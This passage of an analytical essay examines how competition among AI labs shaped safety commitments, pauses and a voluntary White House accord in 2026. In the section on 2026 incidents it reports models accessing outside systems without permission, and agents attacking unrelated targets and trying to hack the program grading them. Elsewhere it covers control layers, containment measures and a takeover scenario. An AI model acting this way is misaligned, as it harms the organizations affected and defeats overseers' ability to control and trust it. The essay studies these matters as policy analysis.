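The argument for these clauses is stronger for misuse than for accidents. Someone who wants help with a weapon needs only one unguarded model, so a second one may add little danger. But two systems that might escape control can fail separately. Suppose a rival's system has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, and a lab's own system would have a 5 percent chance without safeguards. If the two risks are independent, releasing the lab's system raises the total risk from 20 to 24 percent, an increase of 4 percentage points, compared with 5 if the lab had no rival.

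Clauses that let companies relax their safeguards when a rival does can allow the least careful developer to weaken everyone else's. They may also discourage that developer from dropping safeguards first, because it can't expect the others to stay slow. This deterrent works only if rivals can see which safeguards a company has dropped, so OpenAI's promise to announce any change matters.

### OpenAI's code red and Anthropic's pause commitment

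Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the lead in November 2025. In early December, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declared a "code red" and told staff to focus on improving ChatGPT. OpenAI delayed work on advertising, health and shopping tools, and a personal assistant. It released GPT-5.2 on December 11. According to the Journal, some employees had wanted more time to improve the model, but Fidji Simo, an OpenAI executive, said the code red hadn't determined the release date.

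This is a clear case of a company working harder because a rival had caught up. It is much weaker evidence of corner-cutting, because the company reportedly sacrificed other products rather than safety tests. The structural biologists Hill and Stein surveyed also planned to work much faster when they expected a rival, but to drop only a few of their checks.

The heads of two labs have said they would rather go slower. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he replied. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach, as Fudenberg and Koh recount.

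From 2023, Anthropic's safety policy committed the company to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards, whatever other companies did. It withdrew that commitment in February. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense when competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It also cited slow government action and the difficulty of measuring how dangerous a model is.

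According to Time, Anthropic's new policy commits it to a delay only if it believes both that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. This resembles the pacing strategy in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where only the leader pauses and a follower always races, because a follower's pause would not make anyone safer.

The February change is the event in this period most directly linked to rivalry, because Anthropic gave competition as a reason for it. But removing a promise doesn't necessarily change what a company does in practice. The approach of dangerous capabilities may also explain the timing. A commitment to pause at a given level of dangerous capability barely constrains a company while its models are far below that level, but constrains it much more once they come near. Anthropic might therefore have withdrawn the commitment in 2026 even if its rivals had been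 no closer than before.

### Incidents and pauses in 2026

By early August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed cases in which models reached outside their test environments. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counts four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models accessed other organizations' systems without permission. The most serious incident involved OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. According to Amodei, a swarm of AI agents in that incident attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded their work.

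On August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, Axios reported. It again stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI reports that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds.

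These pauses came when OpenAI was almost level with its main rivals, which is when prediction 2 implies labs will be least careful. Incidents explain the pauses better than the state of the race does, since the September pause followed directly from a failure of containment. The pauses also sacrificed little progress. At 20 points a year on Epoch's index, a lab that lost 11 days of progress would be about 0.6 points behind, far less than the uncertainty in a typical score.

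OpenAI seems to have been less careful earlier. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report that people inside OpenAI raised safety concerns, and executives dismissed them, months before the company's models started breaking into other organizations' systems. If the report is right, the company slowed down only after the danger had become visible. That fits the argument that small failures can make a lab more careful, but it also suggests that staff warnings weren't enough.

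### The call to pace the frontier

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12, between OpenAI's two pauses. He said he had changed his mind about speed because AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and because the Hugging Face incident had shown how a group of agents could misbehave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

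The essay proposed three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators roughly the same access that its employees have. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with government help where competition law got in the way. Finally, governments would seek an agreement with countries such as China. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which lets others verify its conduct but doesn't slow it down.

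Fudenberg and Koh report that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter urging the US government to support international work on the tools needed for pacing. They also note critics' warning that government intervention could mainly protect established companies. A leader has something to gain if everyone slows by the same amount, because it keeps its place. Even a lab that intends to race would like its rivals to slow down, so a lab's support for a general slowdown is weak evidence of how it would behave alone.

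Anthropic faced other pressures when the essay appeared. An employee had quit days earlier over safety concerns, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026), which quotes The New York Times. In June, the government had also applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and forced the company to withdraw them from public access, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank. A company that expects more such orders has a reason to propose limits of its own choosing.

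Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares. In its leaked prospectus, Basu reports, the company set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Such warnings can protect a company from lawsuits, so they are poor evidence of what its managers believe. Altman said OpenAI would postpone its own listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", though the company was reportedly still seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Postponing the listing removes one source of pressure for quick results, but OpenAI still needs money.

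Some evidence from outside the companies supports the explanation that the danger itself had grown. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that METR's findings put AI's contribution to its own progress five months ahead of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario. All of the project's forecasters now think that AI will probably automate AI research in 2027. Previously, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at only 50 percent. The forecasters don't run a lab and had no shares to sell, but much of their evidence came from Anthropic's data.

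### The White House accord

The accord of September 29 turned some of this concern into a common set of promises. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. It asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control, which Mascellino describes:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and access to computer systems in unintended ways.
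2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord mentions that laws might eventually make sense, but it creates no legal duty. President Trump called it "morally binding". He also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that companies were accepting responsibility.

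The accord could solve part of the prisoner's dilemma, because no signatory falls behind the others by paying for audits if they all pay. But it sets no limit on speed, so a company could pass every audit and still train its next model as fast as its chips allow. In Gan's model, the accord leaves the race as fast as before because each lab gains as much as ever from getting ahead.

Audits might also help labs trust one another, since it is hard for a lab to see when a rival skips a test. But the reports go to the company's own board, so a lab still won't know whether its rivals are keeping their promises unless the auditors also publish their findings or share them with the other signatories.

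Incidents and public pressure explain the accord better than any change in the capability gap between labs. Its clause on unintended access closely matches that summer's incidents, and CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) reports that calls for tighter rules were growing when the companies signed. The companies may also have wanted a voluntary accord to delay stricter laws.

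### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, Anthropic went further than its September commitment. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company had postponed pretraining its next model until at least January to address safety and security concerns. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The passage StanislavKrym quotes describes a delay of at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei denied that any incident had caused the delay.

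He called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. It is about half of Fable 5.2's three-month lead over the best models of October. Yet in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project estimates the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, and adds that this is probably a slight underestimate. The two judgments are compatible because Anthropic delayed the start of one training run but kept doing research, and the run can use whatever the company learns in the meantime.

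Counting the days of delay also leaves out what Anthropic does with the time. The six weeks could be worth far more than three days of slower progress if better security prevents the theft of the model, or if better alignment makes it less likely to misbehave. Nobody outside the company can yet tell how much its security or alignment has improved.

Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day waiting period during which it won't use a new frontier model for capability research. Amodei wants a law that sets the wait at 60 to 90 days. The table shows how much later each milestone would arrive if companies kept to such a rule throughout the takeoff. The first two columns of results come from Lifland, and the last comes from Gould and Bostock (2026), *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (ASI is artificial superintelligence).

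| Waiting period | AI automates AI research | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days (60 in the last column) | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

The effect builds up because every new generation of models has to wait. It stays modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. All of these estimates use the AI Futures Project's model of takeoff, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. The estimates fall well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped pacing might provide. Lifland argues that even a year or two would be too little and that labs should pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States negotiates with China.

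The delay suggests how Anthropic weighs the race. By the earlier calculation, a six-week delay would cost a lab about 1 percent of a year's sales if it is competing for its next turn in the lead, and about two-thirds of a year's sales if the first self-improving system brings an enormous prize. A company that accepts the delay either doubts it is giving up the larger amount or thinks haste would be very dangerous.

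Anthropic may also have had other motives for the delay. It announced the delay 11 days after its shares began trading, when bad news could no longer hurt the share sale. That might explain the timing, but a listed company still has no obvious financial reason to hold back its next product. The delay also supports Amodei's campaign for legislation, since he presents Anthropic's actions as demonstrating the principles he wants to apply to everyone. A law that bound Anthropic's rivals would make up for some of what Anthropic loses by waiting.

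OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree not to train models below certain levels of perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, until they can understand and monitor AI better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, welcome the idea but warn that developers could game the measure and build very capable models while staying within the limit.

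### Testing the predictions against these events

The code red supports the first part of Prediction 2, that effort peaks when rivals are close, because OpenAI moved staff to its main product within weeks of losing the lead. The second part, about corner-cutting, fits the reports of shorter tests, the clauses about rivals, and Anthropic's change of policy in February. It also fits the November delay, which came when Anthropic was ahead, but it does not predict OpenAI's pauses.

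The closeness of the race is also unlikely to explain why companies became more cautious during 2026, because it hardly changed. The three leading American labs were close in February, when Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment, and still close in late summer, when OpenAI stopped training and Amodei called for pacing. Over the same period, the number of serious incidents, the apparent speed of AI research and the government's willingness to intervene all changed a great deal.

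Rivalry may also encourage some safety work. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". When new employees join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He thinks the effect is strongest when the leading company sets the example. His account is based on his own company's recruiting. The effect would apply best to practices that outsiders can see, since a rival could copy a published safety report more easily than a month of extra testing.

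Prediction 4, that steeper prizes lower quality, seems at first to fit the evidence less well. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* predicts that AI's growing ability to speed up its own development will increase competitive pressure. The expected prize for coming first has therefore probably grown, yet both OpenAI and Anthropic have made sacrifices to be more careful.

However, the danger may have grown faster than the prize. In the earlier example, a lab competing for the first self-improving system would accept up to a 2.5 percent chance of ruin to gain a month. If it came to believe that gaining that month added 3 percentage points of risk instead of 1, it would slow down even though the prize hadn't changed. Because the danger and the prize changed at once, we can't tell from these events what a steeper prize does by itself. Hill and Stein's comparison of two kinds of biology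 lab is still better evidence of that.

### Data that would separate the explanations

The most useful data would be how long each company tests each model and how large its lead was when testing began, because each explanation implies a different relationship between the two.

| Explanation | Expected pattern in testing time |
|---|---|
| Close rivals | Shorter at every company when the next lab is closer |
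| Incidents | Longer for a while at the company that had the incident, and less so elsewhere |
| Law | A change when a law takes effect, only at the companies it covers |
| Public pressure | More published reports after bad news, with little change in unpublished tests |
| Stock-market listing | A change at one company around the date of its listing |
| Higher assessed risk | Longer for models with worrying early results, whatever the lead |

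Researchers studying whether a lab's lead affects how long it tests its models have to measure the lead before testing begins, because longer testing delays release and shrinks the lead. Unexpected releases by rivals would give a cleaner comparison. If a competitor suddenly overtakes a company that has two models in testing, and the company then shortens the planned testing of the one that competes most directly with the new release, rivalry is the most likely cause.

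The number of days a lab spends on testing could be misleading on its own, since automation lets a lab do more in less time. Evaluators should also record which tests the lab had planned, how many it dropped, how much computing power and staff time it used, and whether it tested the final model or an earlier version. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic has begun working with could collect this information at several companies and publish it once it is no longer commercially sensitive.

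About 50 releases would usually be enough to detect the effect of a lab's lead on testing time if each month of lead adds two days of testing, leads typically vary by about two months, and testing times vary by about ten days for unrelated reasons. Three labs that each released eight models a year would produce that many in about two years.
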